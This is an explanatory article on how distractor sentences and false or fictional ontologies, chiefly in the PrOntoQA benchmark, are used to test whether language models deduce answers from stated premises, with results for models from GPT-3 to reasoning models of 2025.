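# Distractor Facts and Counterfactual Ontologies as Tests of Language-Model Reasoning

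## Valid inference, world knowledge and irrelevant facts

Distractor facts and counterfactual ontologies are two ways to test how a language model reaches its answers to logic problems. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. In doing so, it also learns facts about the world, such as that cats are mammals and that snakes are cold-blooded, which makes its performance on logic problems hard to interpret. Suppose a model reads that every cat is a mammal, that every mammal is warm-blooded and that Alex is a cat, and answers that Alex is warm-blooded. It may have worked this out from the three statements, or it may have ignored the first two and relied on what it had learned about cats in training.

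Researchers avoid the difficulty by changing a problem without changing its logic. They add statements irrelevant to the answer (distractors) or rewrite the problem's statements to contradict common knowledge (a counterfactual, or false, ontology). A system that worked only from the stated premises would give the right answer before and after the change. If a model's accuracy drops, that is evidence that it was relying on something else.

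The approach relies on two facts of elementary logic. Whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises does not depend on whether the premises are true, and a conclusion that follows still follows when premises are added.

### Validity and truth

Logicians call an argument valid when it is impossible for its premises to be true and its conclusion false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so every toaster is a time-travel device. Both premises and the conclusion are false, but the argument is valid because if the premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so the toaster argument is not sound.

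On the dominant view among logicians, an argument's validity depends only on its form. "Every toaster is made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device" is valid because it has the form "every A is a B, every B is a C, so every A is a C". Any argument of that form is valid, whatever terms replace the letters. An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true. "Every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope" had true premises and a true conclusion while he was pope, but it has the same invalid form as "every basketball is round, the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball".

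People sometimes confuse whether an argument is valid with whether its premises are true. This is called belief bias, and *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites work from 1983 on such effects. For example, a reader who finds golden toasters implausible may call an argument about them invalid when only its premises are false.

### The rule that does the work

Nearly all the deductions in this field use one rule, modus ponens, by which Q follows from P and "if P then Q" (written P → Q).

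Problems about cats and mammals need a little more, because "every cat is a mammal" is a statement about everything and not about Alex. Written out, it is ∀x (cat(x) → mammal(x)), or "for every x, if x is a cat then x is a mammal". A second rule, universal elimination, allows anyone to put a particular name in place of x, which gives "if Alex is a cat then Alex is a mammal". Modus ponens then finishes the job. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, fold the two moves into a single step, which they call a hop:

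from f(a) and ∀x (f(x) → g(x)), infer g(a).

Here a is an individual, and f and g are concepts or properties. The conclusion of one hop can serve as a premise of the next, so the number of hops roughly measures a problem's length.

### One problem in four versions

In this literature, an ontology is a small set of concepts with "every A is a B" links between them and properties attached to them. Saparov and He wrote a program, PrOntoQA, that generates such ontologies and questions about them. They distinguish three kinds of ontology. A true ontology uses real concept names and agrees with the world. A fictional ontology uses invented names such as "wumpus", which nobody can know anything about. A false ontology uses real names but links them at random, so it very probably contains a statement like "all mammals are cats".

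Fictional and false ontologies both prevent a model from simply recalling the answer. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain that world knowledge has no bearing on a problem with a fictional ontology, while a false ontology requires the model to override that knowledge.

The table below sets the same two-hop problem four times. The question throughout is "True or false: Alex is warm-blooded".

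| Version | Premises | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| True ontology | Every cat is a mammal. Every mammal is warm-blooded. Alex is a cat. | Alex is a cat, so Alex is a mammal, so Alex is warm-blooded. |
| Fictional ontology | Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is warm-blooded. Alex is a wumpus. | Alex is a wumpus, so Alex is a tumpus, so Alex is warm-blooded. |
| False ontology | Every snake is a spider. Every spider is warm-blooded. Alex is a snake. | Alex is a snake, so Alex is a spider, so Alex is warm-blooded. |
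| False ontology with a distractor | Every frog is not warm-blooded. Every snake is a spider. Every spider is warm-blooded. Alex is a snake. | Alex is a snake, so Alex is a spider, so Alex is warm-blooded. |

All three versions have the same derivation when written in symbols. Let A stand for cat, wumpus or snake, B for mammal, tumpus or spider respectively, C for warm-blooded, and a for Alex.

1. A(a), a premise
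2. ∀x (A(x) → B(x)), a premise
3. B(a), by a hop from 1 and 2
4. ∀x (B(x) → C(x)), a premise
5. C(a), by a hop from 3 and 4

The statement about frogs appears nowhere in it. The right answer is "true" in all four versions.

Three systems could answer the question in different ways. The first recalls facts about the kind of thing Alex is and answers from those. The second matches words: it searches the text for a sentence ending in "warm-blooded" and answers "false" if that sentence contains "not" and "true" if it doesn't. The third deduces the answer.

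| Version | Recalling facts | Matching words | Deducing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ontology | "true" | "true" | "true" |
| Fictional ontology | no basis for an answer, so a guess | "true" | "true" |
| False ontology | "false", since snakes are cold-blooded | "true" | "true" |
| False ontology with a distractor | "false" | "false" if it stops at the first match, otherwise a guess | "true" |

The true ontology doesn't help distinguish the three systems. The fictional ontology helps identify the system that relies on recall, but only by forcing it to guess, and a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time. The false ontology works better for this purpose because recall produces a definite wrong answer.

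Word matching succeeds on all of the first three. It works whenever exactly one rule in the text mentions the property being asked about, and a simple problem generator can easily produce such text. Saparov and He describe this shortcut and counter it by inventing a concept with no link to the rest of the ontology, giving it the opposite of the property in the question, and inserting the resulting sentence at a random place in the text. The frog sentence is built this way. With it, the text has two sentences about being warm-blooded, one with "not" and one without, and the only way to choose between them is to work out which one applies to Alex.

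So only the fourth version separates deduction from both recall and reliance on the first matching sentence. In this instance, both alternatives lead to "false".

The pattern in the table needs two qualifications. The first is that false ontologies do not always lead to a conclusion that conflicts with world knowledge, as the one in the example does. Dutta and colleagues give one in which vertebrates are carnivores, carnivores are spicy and Rex is a vertebrate, so Rex is spicy. World knowledge contradicts the premise that all vertebrates are carnivores, but it is little help in deciding whether Rex is spicy, so recall would give no clear answer, much as with a wumpus. A false ontology is therefore less likely to mislead a model in some problems than in others.

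The other qualification is that a more careful word-matcher might find "snake" beside Alex's name, follow it to "every snake is a spider", and follow "spider" to "warm-blooded". These steps are the same as the two-hop derivation, so for problems this simple there may be no useful difference between following the right words and deducing. The distractor rules out the cruder habit of going by the property alone.

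### Why an extra premise cannot undo a deduction

Classical logic, the standard system in mathematics and in most textbooks, is monotonic. If a conclusion follows from a set of premises, it also follows from any larger set that contains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) has this as a theorem, the rule of weakening. With Γ₁ and Γ₂ for sets of premises, φ for a conclusion and ⊢ for "there is a derivation of", it reads:

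if Γ₁ ⊢ φ and Γ₁ ⊆ Γ₂, then Γ₂ ⊢ φ.

For derivations made of hops the proof is almost immediate. Each line is either a premise or the result of a hop from earlier lines. The larger set still contains every premise that the derivation used, so anyone can copy the old derivation out line by line and it will still be correct. (The general proof takes more care with two rules for "every" and "some", neither of which these problems need.)

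The definition of validity also implies that adding a premise cannot make a valid argument invalid. An argument is valid if no interpretation of its words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Adding a premise can rule out interpretations in which all the premises are true, but it cannot introduce new ones, so it cannot create a counterexample.

In ordinary reasoning, unlike valid deduction, new information can overturn a conclusion. Most people told that Tweety is a bird will suppose that Tweety flies, then take it back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) uses this case to introduce a family of formal systems for such inferences. People can withdraw the conclusion because "birds usually fly" allows exceptions, unlike a strict rule such as "every spider is warm-blooded." In conversation, people also usually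 mention a fact for a reason, so it is reasonable for a listener to look for its relevance. A fair test therefore has to make clear that its rules are strict and that only the stated premises count.

The distractor also has to be consistent with everything else in the problem. Suppose the extra sentence were "every snake is not warm-blooded". The original derivation would still be valid, by monotonicity, but the opposite answer could be derived in one hop. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, "true" and "false" would be equally derivable and the question would have no single right answer. The frog sentence doesn't create a contradiction because nothing in the text implies that Alex is a frog.

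Much the same happens when a system brings its own knowledge to a false ontology. Adding the real-world fact "No snake is warm-blooded" to the third version as an unstated premise produces exactly this contradiction. A model that then answers "false" may have made a valid inference from a premise that was not in the problem.

Monotonicity justifies the claim that adding distractors would not change an ideal reasoner's answer, but distractors can still make the problem harder. The frog sentence is easy to set aside because no chain of rules leads from Alex to frogs. "Every snake is a musician" would be more troublesome because it licenses a valid step to "Alex is a musician", which does not help prove the answer. Saparov and He call this kind of step misleading. If two rules apply at each of five steps, and every branch runs to the full length, a system that works forward from Alex faces up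 to 2⁵ = 32 paths, of which perhaps one ends at the property in the question. Accuracy may therefore fall when distractors are added because the system fails to find a proof that still exists, even if it does not rely on world knowledge.

### Worked examples and written steps

A person gives a language model a task by writing a prompt, a text that the model continues. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains several worked examples of the task, followed by a new case with the answer missing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) contrasts this with fine-tuning, which trains the model further and changes its internal numerical settings. Few-shot prompting leaves those settings unchanged, and the examples affect only the answer to that prompt. One-shot prompting uses one example, and zero-shot prompting uses an instruction with no examples.

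In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added intermediate steps to the examples in a prompt. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11, but theirs first shows that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given a prompt full of such examples, a model tends to write out steps of its own before its answer, and these steps are its chain of thought. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explicit instructions to write out the reasoning later replaced such examples, and developers now also train reasoning models to write long chains before they answer.

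For logic problems, Saparov and He gave the model eight complete examples, each with the premises, the question, the steps and a final "true" or "false". A ninth problem followed without the steps or the answer. They generated the examples in the same way as the test problem, which is also useful because a model told that snakes are spiders has already seen eight problems in which the answer followed from the stated premises.

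The written steps are valuable because a bare "true" or "false" reveals little about how the model reasoned. In the fourth version above, a model that writes "Alex is a snake, snakes are cold-blooded" has used a fact from outside the problem. One that writes "Alex is a frog" has made something up, and one that reaches "Alex is a spider" is on the right path. Saparov and He could automate this check because their problems use only a few sentence patterns. A program can turn each sentence the model writes into a logical formula and test whether it follows from the premises and earlier steps.

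Wei and colleagues say that a chain of thought suggests how the model might have reached an answer, but they leave open what computation produced it. A flawless written proof shows that the model can write one, but it is weaker evidence that the model's answer depended on that proof.

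## PrOntoQA: true, false and fictional ontologies compared

In 2022, most tests of reasoning scored only a model's final answers. Saparov and He wanted to score the written steps too, and to do so automatically over thousands of problems. Their generator, PrOntoQA ("Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering"), therefore creates each problem in logic, then translates it into English simple enough to be parsed back into logic.

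### From an ontology to a question

The generator begins with a chain of three to ten concepts, some of which also have a property. In one of the true ontologies the chain is

cat → carnivore → mammal → vertebrate → animal

and the properties are that carnivores are not herbivorous, mammals are warm-blooded and animals are multicellular. An ontology of this shape is called linear, because no concept has more than one other directly below it.

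To make a proof, the generator picks a starting concept at random and assigns an individual to it, for instance "Fae is a cat". It then moves up the chain one hop at a time. The first hop gives "Fae is a carnivore". The next hop can lead to another concept ("Fae is a mammal") or to a property ("Fae is not herbivorous"). The proof ends when it has the number of hops the experimenter asked for.

The generator then turns each link and each property into a sentence, varying the wording slightly ("every cat is a carnivore" or "cats are carnivores"). Half the time, at random, it asks about the conclusion of the proof, and the answer is "true". Otherwise it asks about the opposite ("True or false: Fae is herbivorous"), and the answer is "false". A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores about 50%. The generator also writes out the proof in English, which is used as the chain of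 thought in the worked examples and as a standard for grading the model's steps.

Random links would not work for true ontologies, so Saparov and He wrote three of these by hand, and the generator picks among them.

### Grading a written proof

The grading program turns each sentence of the model's answer into a formula and tries to prove it from the premises and the lines before it. A formula that is a premise or repeats an earlier line needs no further proof. For any other formula g(a), the program looks for a rule ∀x (f(x) → g(x)) and tries to prove f(a) in the same way, working backwards until it reaches the premises or runs out of rules. It also counts the steps to check whether the model skipped any.

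Each step receives a grade for validity, atomicity and utility.

- **Validity** is about whether the step follows. A strictly valid step follows by hops alone. A broadly valid step needs a rule that the worked examples never use, the one that joins "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" into "cats are mammals". Any other step is invalid.
- **Atomicity** is about the size of the step. An atomic step applies one rule once. Copying out a premise counts as a step, so a model that draws a conclusion without stating the rule behind it has taken two steps at once.
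- **Utility** is about direction. A step is misleading if it starts from lines of the correct proof and arrives at something outside it. Otherwise it is correct.

Suppose the goal is to show that Fae is not herbivorous, and the model has already reached "Fae is a carnivore".

| What the model writes next | Grade |
|---|---|
| Every carnivore is not herbivorous. Fae is not herbivorous. | strictly valid, atomic, correct |
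| Every carnivore is a mammal. Fae is a mammal. | strictly valid, atomic, misleading |
| Fae is a mammal. | strictly valid, not atomic, misleading |
| Every cat is not herbivorous. | broadly valid, correct |
| Every carnivore is a cat. | invalid |

The misleading step in the second row is logically valid, but nothing that follows from being a mammal in this problem helps determine whether Fae is herbivorous. To finish the proof, the model has to return to "Fae is a carnivore" and apply a different rule.

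A proof step is canonical if it is strictly valid, atomic and correct. Saparov and He counted a proof as correct if an unbroken path of acceptable steps led from the premises to the conclusion, even if the proof contained other lines that were not acceptable. They tried four definitions of "acceptable" and compared each with label accuracy, the share of right final answers. Accepting only canonical steps matched label accuracy poorly and probably underrated the models, which sometimes skipped steps as people do. Accepting any valid step matched it best, and the main results use that definition.

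Even a model that wrote only "Fae is not herbivorous", with no steps, would pass this lenient measure, because the grading program can fill in the missing hops.

### The 2022 experiments

Saparov and He ran their main tests in September 2022 on OpenAI's GPT-3 and several related models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. They varied the type of ontology, the number of hops (one, three or five) and the order of the sentences. In bottom-up order, the rules appear in the order the proof uses them, with the rule about cats before the rule about carnivores. Top-down order is the reverse. These three variables give 18 combinations. Including the runs on weaker models, which used the top-down order, the study had 48 experiments of 400 questions each.

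Proof accuracy rose with model size, but only text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, beat chance. Its predecessor, text-davinci-001, did no better than the original GPT-3, and the study could not establish the cause of the difference. The results below are all for text-davinci-002.

The model did much better with true ontologies than with false or fictional ones, and its accuracy on the true ones did not fall as the number of hops rose from three to five. Saparov and He attribute this to world knowledge learned in training, which the model could use to skip hops.

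However, part of the advantage of true ontologies may have come from the prompt, because there were only three of them and the worked examples came from the same set as the test question. If the generator chose among the three with equal probability, the chance that none of the eight examples used the test question's ontology was (2/3)⁸, or about 4%, so nearly every prompt contained an example with the same concepts and links. In the fictional and false conditions, each example had its own random links, and a wumpus could be one thing in one example and something else in the next.

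Text-davinci-002 did only slightly worse on false ontologies than on fictional ones. If it had been answering from memory whenever it could, the gap should have been wide, because it would have recalled wrong answers about snakes but had nothing to recall about wumpuses. The small gap suggests that the model mostly followed the stated premises, but the evidence is weak because random links often produce conclusions that common knowledge doesn't settle either way, like the one about a spicy vertebrate in the example from Dutta and colleagues.

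Sentence order began to matter as the proofs got longer. The model did quite well on one-hop and three-hop problems, but on five-hop problems in top-down order its accuracy fell to about chance. With fictional ontologies it was 54.5%, with a margin of error of about five points either way on a sample of 400 questions.

A model that only guessed the conclusion could pass about half the time because of the loophole in the lenient measure. But text-davinci-002 nearly always wrote out its steps, so few of its passes can have been guesses of that kind. It seems to have found a real proof for about half the problems and failed on the rest.

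*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that newer models still did best when the premises came in the order of the proof, even though the order is logically irrelevant.

### Valid steps in the wrong direction

On five-hop fictional problems, about 93% of the model's steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid, yet almost half of its proofs in top-down order failed. To find out why, Saparov and He looked for the first non-canonical step in each failed proof. By far the most common kind was a step that was valid and atomic but misleading. Most of the failed proofs also contained invalid steps, but these usually came later.

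One of their examples uses this chain:

jompus → rompus → zumpus → tumpus → wumpus → impus → dumpus → vumpus → numpus

In one problem, the model is told that Alex is a zumpus and that dumpuses are not hot, and it must decide whether "Alex is hot" is true or false. The model reasoned correctly from zumpus up to dumpus, where two rules applied. "Every dumpus is not hot" would have finished the proof, but the model used "dumpuses are vumpuses" and continued to numpus, the top of the chain. No rule applies to numpuses, but the model wrote that numpuses are jompuses, an invalid step that took it back to the bottom of the chain. It then climbed to zumpus again, concluded that Alex is feisty (a property of zumpuses) and answered "true", although the right answer is "false".

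This problem requires almost no search. Each concept in a linear ontology leads to at most one further concept and one property, and everything that follows about Alex fits into twelve lines, six with concepts and six with properties. A model that wrote down all twelve would have included "Alex is not hot". The word "greedy" in the title of the 2022 paper fits what text-davinci-002 did here, since a greedy algorithm takes whichever step looks best at the moment and does not reconsider it.

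The model sometimes recovered from misleading steps and completed a correct proof, but the longer it stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. Smaller models' first error was more often an invalid or skipped step. Greater size seems to have improved individual steps more than the choice of which step to take.

Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 five-hop problems. With self-consistency, the model wrote 40 proofs for each question and a program kept the one with the highest combined probability. Accuracy was 56%. The
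second remedy added wrong turns and recoveries to the worked examples so that they showed a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end and then backs up to try another. Accuracy was 55%. Neither figure differs significantly from 54.5%, although with so few questions an improvement of several points could have gone unnoticed. Inspection of individual problems showed that where the model went wrong, it had given the wrong proofs a higher probability than the right one, so sampling more proofs might not help.

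### What one added sentence does

The problems in these experiments contain a distractor. Saparov and He found that without any distractors, the model gave the right true-or-false answer almost every time. That accuracy doesn't show that the model had mastered deduction, because there is an easier way to get the answers when there are no distractors.

The easier way is to match words. Without a distractor, only one sentence mentions the property in the question. That sentence always describes a concept that the individual falls under, so it agrees with the right answer. In Fae's problem, it is "every carnivore is not herbivorous".

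With "every snake is herbivorous" added, a system that only matches words finds two sentences that support opposite answers, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The proof about Fae is unchanged and not much harder to find.

A drop in label accuracy after a change like this has at least two possible explanations. The added sentence may have confused the model, or it may have removed a cue that had been raising the score. In the second case, the model was never deducing as well as its earlier score implied. The model's written steps can help distinguish the two. If it brings snakes into its proof, the extra text has misled it, since a model that had only lost its cue would have no particular reason to mention them.

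The distractor leaves a subtler cue in place, because its concept appears only once in the text, while the concept that has the property appears at least twice, once with the property and once in a link. A system could ignore any sentence whose subject appears nowhere else and then go back to matching words. Text-davinci-002 doesn't seem to have done this, since the number of hops would then have made little difference to its answers.

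Later researchers combined false ontologies with distractors in a harder setting. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) used PrOntoQA to test frontier models at three points over eighteen months.

### Other rules and longer searches

The problems described so far use a single rule of deduction. In 2023 the same two authors and five colleagues published a follow-up, *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models Using OOD Examples*. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning that the test problems differ from the worked examples in the prompt. Their generator, PrOntoQA-OOD, adds rules for "and" and "or", proof by cases and proof by contradiction, and can include distractors. In a proof by cases, someone who knows that Alex is a cat or a dog assumes each in turn and shows that Alex is a mammal either way.

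The four models tested could combine rules that the worked examples had shown only separately, but they had more trouble with proofs longer than those in the examples. They also needed an example of a proof by cases or by contradiction before they could produce one. Both kinds of proof require making a temporary assumption and later dropping it, which a chain of hops never requires.

Strong models now solve nearly all of the original problems. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o scored about 99% on PrOntoQA and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%, whether or not the prompt asked for a chain of thought. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored about 64%, but fine-tuning on worked proofs raised that to over 99%.

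Planning becomes difficult again when a wrong turn takes longer to reveal itself. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, measure this by lookahead, the number of steps that a system must search ahead to know which next step is right. If P is the path to the goal and the Sᵢ are the other paths from the same starting point, the lookahead is

L = min{|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|}.

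In a linear PrOntoQA problem, choosing the right step requires looking only one step ahead. At the concept that has the wanted property, the goal is one step away. At any earlier concept, the only alternative to continuing along the chain is a step to some other property, where the path ends. So text-davinci-002 was failing at forks where one step of lookahead would have been enough.

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, gave newer models proof problems with invented terms and lookaheads from 2 to 800, and asked only for the next step. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 stayed accurate at greater lookaheads than GPT-4o, but their accuracy began to collapse between lookaheads of 10 and 64. It settled near one half with two possible next steps and near one quarter with four, as it would if the models were guessing. These models could handle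 the one-step forks of 2022, but had not acquired a search method that works at any depth.

Training can raise the limit. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on problems whose lookahead increased in stages. The model then chose the right next step 98% of the time on problems with lookaheads up to 256, without writing any intermediate steps. With the same amount of training but no stages, it chose correctly 45% of the time. Progress slowed during training in a way that suggests each model has a ceiling.

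They also extended PrOntoQA to 64 hops, which required replacing its ontology generator because the original uses only 17 concept names. On this version, the somewhat larger Qwen3-1.7B, answering without a chain of thought, scored 53% before the staged training and 57% after it. Guessing gives 50%, so very little of the skill carried over.

### Inside a model solving fictional problems

A model's written proof does not show what computation produced it. Dutta and colleagues looked for that computation inside Llama-2 7B, a Meta model whose internals researchers can inspect, while the model solved two-hop problems with fictional ontologies.

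Llama-2 7B is a stack of 32 blocks, each containing attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Dutta and colleagues divided the writing of a proof into ten small tasks of three kinds: choosing what to write next, copying a statement from the problem, and drawing a conclusion from two statements. The groups of heads used for the three kinds of task overlapped heavily, although the researchers had expected them to be separate. The heads that mattered for drawing conclusions could also do the choosing and copying. Depending on the task, the researchers could disable between 475 and 663 of the model's 1,024 heads and keep 88% to 100% of its accuracy.

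They also found a change about halfway through the model's blocks. In the lower half, heads moved information between related terms, such as a wumpus and what the problem said it was, but the model's favoured next words still reflected associations from training. After about the 16th block, the favoured words followed the text of the problem. The heads that wrote the answer were all at or above that point. If false ontologies work the same way, the stated premises would override training only in the later blocks. The experiments don't settle this, because they used invented names, for which the model had no learned facts to override.

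Several attention heads wrote the same answer in parallel, drawing on different parts of the text: the problem, the steps the model had already written and, mistakenly, the worked examples. More of them used the model's earlier steps when it had to reach a conclusion. This partly answers the question Wei and colleagues had left open. The model uses its written steps to produce later ones, but it can also reach an answer without them.

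The study covers one model and one short form of problem, and its tests with attention heads disabled counted only the minority of problems that the full model had solved. When the researchers required every written step and the final answer to match, Llama-2 7B scored 35.9% on fictional ontologies and 52.5% on false ones, the reverse of what Saparov and He had found. The two studies differ in model, prompt, sentence format and scoring, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

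One possible reason is how the model tokenizes invented names. Llama-2 splits "wumpus" into three tokens, "w", "ump" and "us", and must reproduce all three each time it writes the name, whereas many ordinary words are single tokens. Invented names remove world knowledge from a problem, but they may also make it harder to process and copy. If so, a fictional ontology is not a neutral baseline, and comparing it with a false one may understate how much the false premises hurt performance.

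## False ontologies with distractors: the hardest PrOntoQA setting, 2023 to 2025

Text-davinci-002 did almost as well on false ontologies as on fictional ones, but GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, did much worse on the false ones. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024) found this in *Steamroller Problems*, in a pilot experiment on models from December 2023. They needed a version of PrOntoQA hard enough to tell the best models apart, and chose false ontologies with distractors. They used that setting in three papers, the last of which covers reasoning models from June 2025.

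### The pilot

Each prompt in the pilot contained only the premises and the question, without worked examples or a request to show steps. McGinness and Baumgartner generated 100 problems for each number of hops.

| Problems | Hops | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ontology | 1 to 5 | 99% | not tested |
| Fictional ontology | 1 to 5 | 90% | not tested |
| False ontology | 1 to 5 | 69% | 97% |
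| False ontology with distractors | 1 to 3 | 49% | 83% |

The problems with distractors have at most three hops and the others have up to five, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. This makes little difference to the averages, because neither model's accuracy depended much on length without distractors. But distractors hurt GPT-4 more on longer problems, lowering its accuracy by two points at one hop (96% to 94%), 12 points at two hops (97% to 85%) and 28 points at three hops (99% to 71%).

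McGinness and Baumgartner report 69% accuracy for GPT-3.5, but their five figures for individual hop counts range from 73% to 81% and average 78%. They don't explain the mismatch, so the 69% is uncertain. Both 69% and 78% are well below the 90% for fictional ontologies.

That gap is the pilot's best evidence that a model was relying on world knowledge. McGinness and Baumgartner point out that without distractors, a model can get the right answer just by counting how often "not" appears. A model that did only this would score the same whatever the concepts were called, but GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 99% to 90% when the names were invented, and dropped again when the premises were false.

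False premises alone barely lowered GPT-4's accuracy. It did badly only when there were distractors and the proofs got longer, which looks more like trouble finding the proof than interference from world knowledge. Testing GPT-4 on fictional ontologies with distractors would check this. If it scored about 83% there too, the false premises played no part. McGinness and Baumgartner never ran that condition, or true ontologies with distractors, in the pilot or the later papers. GPT-3.5 couldn't have settled the question because its score of 49% was already at chance.

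They preferred false ontologies to fictional ones because invented names appear in combinations that occur almost nowhere except in PrOntoQA. A model whose training data included leaked PrOntoQA problems might do well on such names just because it had seen them before.

### What the distractors look like

In one 17-sentence problem from the main experiment, the question is whether Alex is luminous. The answer, "true", follows in three hops from four of the sentences: Alex is a sheep, sheep are felines, felines are snakes, and snakes are luminous.

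Of the other 13 sentences, only one is a shortcut-blocking distractor of the kind that Saparov and He used in 2022. It states that dogs are not luminous, and nothing in the text implies that Alex is a dog. The remaining 12 all apply to Alex. Sheep are mammals as well as felines, felines are carnivores as well as snakes, and snakes are also cats and animals. Most of these concepts have their own property. The text also states that Alex is a vertebrate and that vertebrates are cows.

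A system that applied every rule it could would make 14 valid deductions about Alex, but it needs only three of them. Wrong turns also take slightly longer to detect than in the linear ontologies of 2022. A system can go from "Alex is a feline" to "Alex is a carnivore" and then to "Alex is opaque" before the path ends, so it has to look ahead two steps instead of one.

Distractors also made the prompts much longer, raising the average at three hops from 42 tokens to 124. GPT-4's 28-point loss at three hops could therefore come from the extra text, the side branches, the loss of the "not" cue or some mixture of these, and the pilot can't separate them.

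### Six prompts

McGinness and Baumgartner's main experiment used six prompts and 300 problems per condition, 100 each at one, two and three hops. They tried between two and ten wordings of each prompt and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy, which probably raised the scores a little.

The simplest prompt is the question alone, as in the pilot. A second asks the model to explain its thinking step by step. A third adds a worked example in which cats are birds, no bird swims, and so a cat called Whiskers doesn't swim. The example is a small false ontology that shows the model one case in which the answer follows from premises that contradict common knowledge.

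The other three prompts teach strategies from automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs. McGinness and Baumgartner wanted to know whether a language model would do better if it followed one. The following problem, a cut-down relative of the one about sheep, is enough to show how they work. Alex is a sheep, the question is whether Alex is luminous, and the rules are:

1. Every sheep is a mammal.
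2. Every sheep is a feline.
3. Every mammal is floral.
4. Every feline is luminous.
5. Every dog is not luminous.

The bottom-up strategy, also called forward chaining, starts from the facts. The model lists the given facts about Alex, goes through the rules, and adds a new fact whenever a rule applies. Rule 1 gives "Alex is a mammal", rule 2 "Alex is a feline", rule 3 "Alex is floral" and rule 4 "Alex is luminous". The last of these is the statement in question, so the answer is "true". Two of the four deductions were unnecessary.

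The top-down strategy, or backward chaining, starts from the question. To show that Alex is luminous, the model looks for a rule about being luminous. Rule 4 applies if Alex is a feline, and rule 2 says that Alex is a feline if Alex is a sheep, which is a given fact. If the model had tried rule 5 first, it would have checked whether Alex is a dog, found no way to show it, and had to go back. The model also has to keep track of every "not" along the way.

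The magic-set strategy comes from 1980s database research and works in both directions. The model first works backwards from the question and marks every rule that could matter, here rules 2, 4 and 5. It discards rules 1 and 3, then works forwards with the rest and reaches "Alex is luminous" in two deductions, without checking whether Alex is floral. This saves little work with five rules but can save a great deal with thousands, which is why theorem provers use such methods.

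### Nine models in eighteen months

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) added three models from August 2024 in *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*. They added three reasoning models from June 2025 in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* and scored all nine models together. The table gives the rounded percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Question only | Step by step | One example | Bottom-up | Top-down | Magic-set |
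|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **December 2023** | | | | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 35 | 34 | 31 | 44 | 36 |
| Gemini Pro | 52 | 38 or 59 | 26 | 28 | 44 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 17 | 25 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **August 2024** | | | | | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 17 | 16 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| **June 2025** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 | not run |
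| OpenAI o3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model that guesses will be wrong about half the time, but not exactly half. To find the range that guessing could plausibly produce, McGinness and Baumgartner used the Wilson score interval. With n answers, a success rate p and a width of Z standard deviations, its ends are

p± = [np + Z²/2 ± Z√(np(1 − p) + Z²/4)] / (n + Z²).

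For p = 0.5, n = 300 and the chosen Z = 3, the range is (154.5 ± 26.4)/309, or 41.5% to 58.5%. Random guessing would produce a score outside this range about three times in a thousand. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro scored within it both when given the question alone and when given the top-down instructions.

The first two papers report 62% accuracy for Gemini Pro with step-by-step prompting, while the third reports 41%. The average answer length is the same in all three, so these look like the same answers scored in different ways, but the third paper doesn't discuss the change.

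Some of the 2025 figures come from incomplete runs. McGinness and Baumgartner lost data because of blank responses, token limits and a limited research budget. The largest gap is for o3 with the bottom-up prompt, where they have only 123 of a planned 300 answers. All 123 were correct, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. If some of the missing answers ran over the token limit, the questions may also have been harder than average. For the other o3 conditions, they have between 280 and 289 answers.

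In the table, the best model's error rate with the question alone fell from 17% in 2023 to 7% in 2024 and 1% in 2025. With each model's best prompt, the lowest error rates for those years were 1.3%, 1.7% and zero. GPT-4 could therefore already solve nearly all of these problems in December 2023 when the prompt told it how to approach them. Most of the improvement over the eighteen months was in how models perform without such instructions.

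The answer lengths are consistent with this. Given only the question, GPT-4 wrote two tokens on average, little more than "True" or "False", while GPT-4o wrote 300 and DeepSeek-R1 more than 1,800. The later models wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

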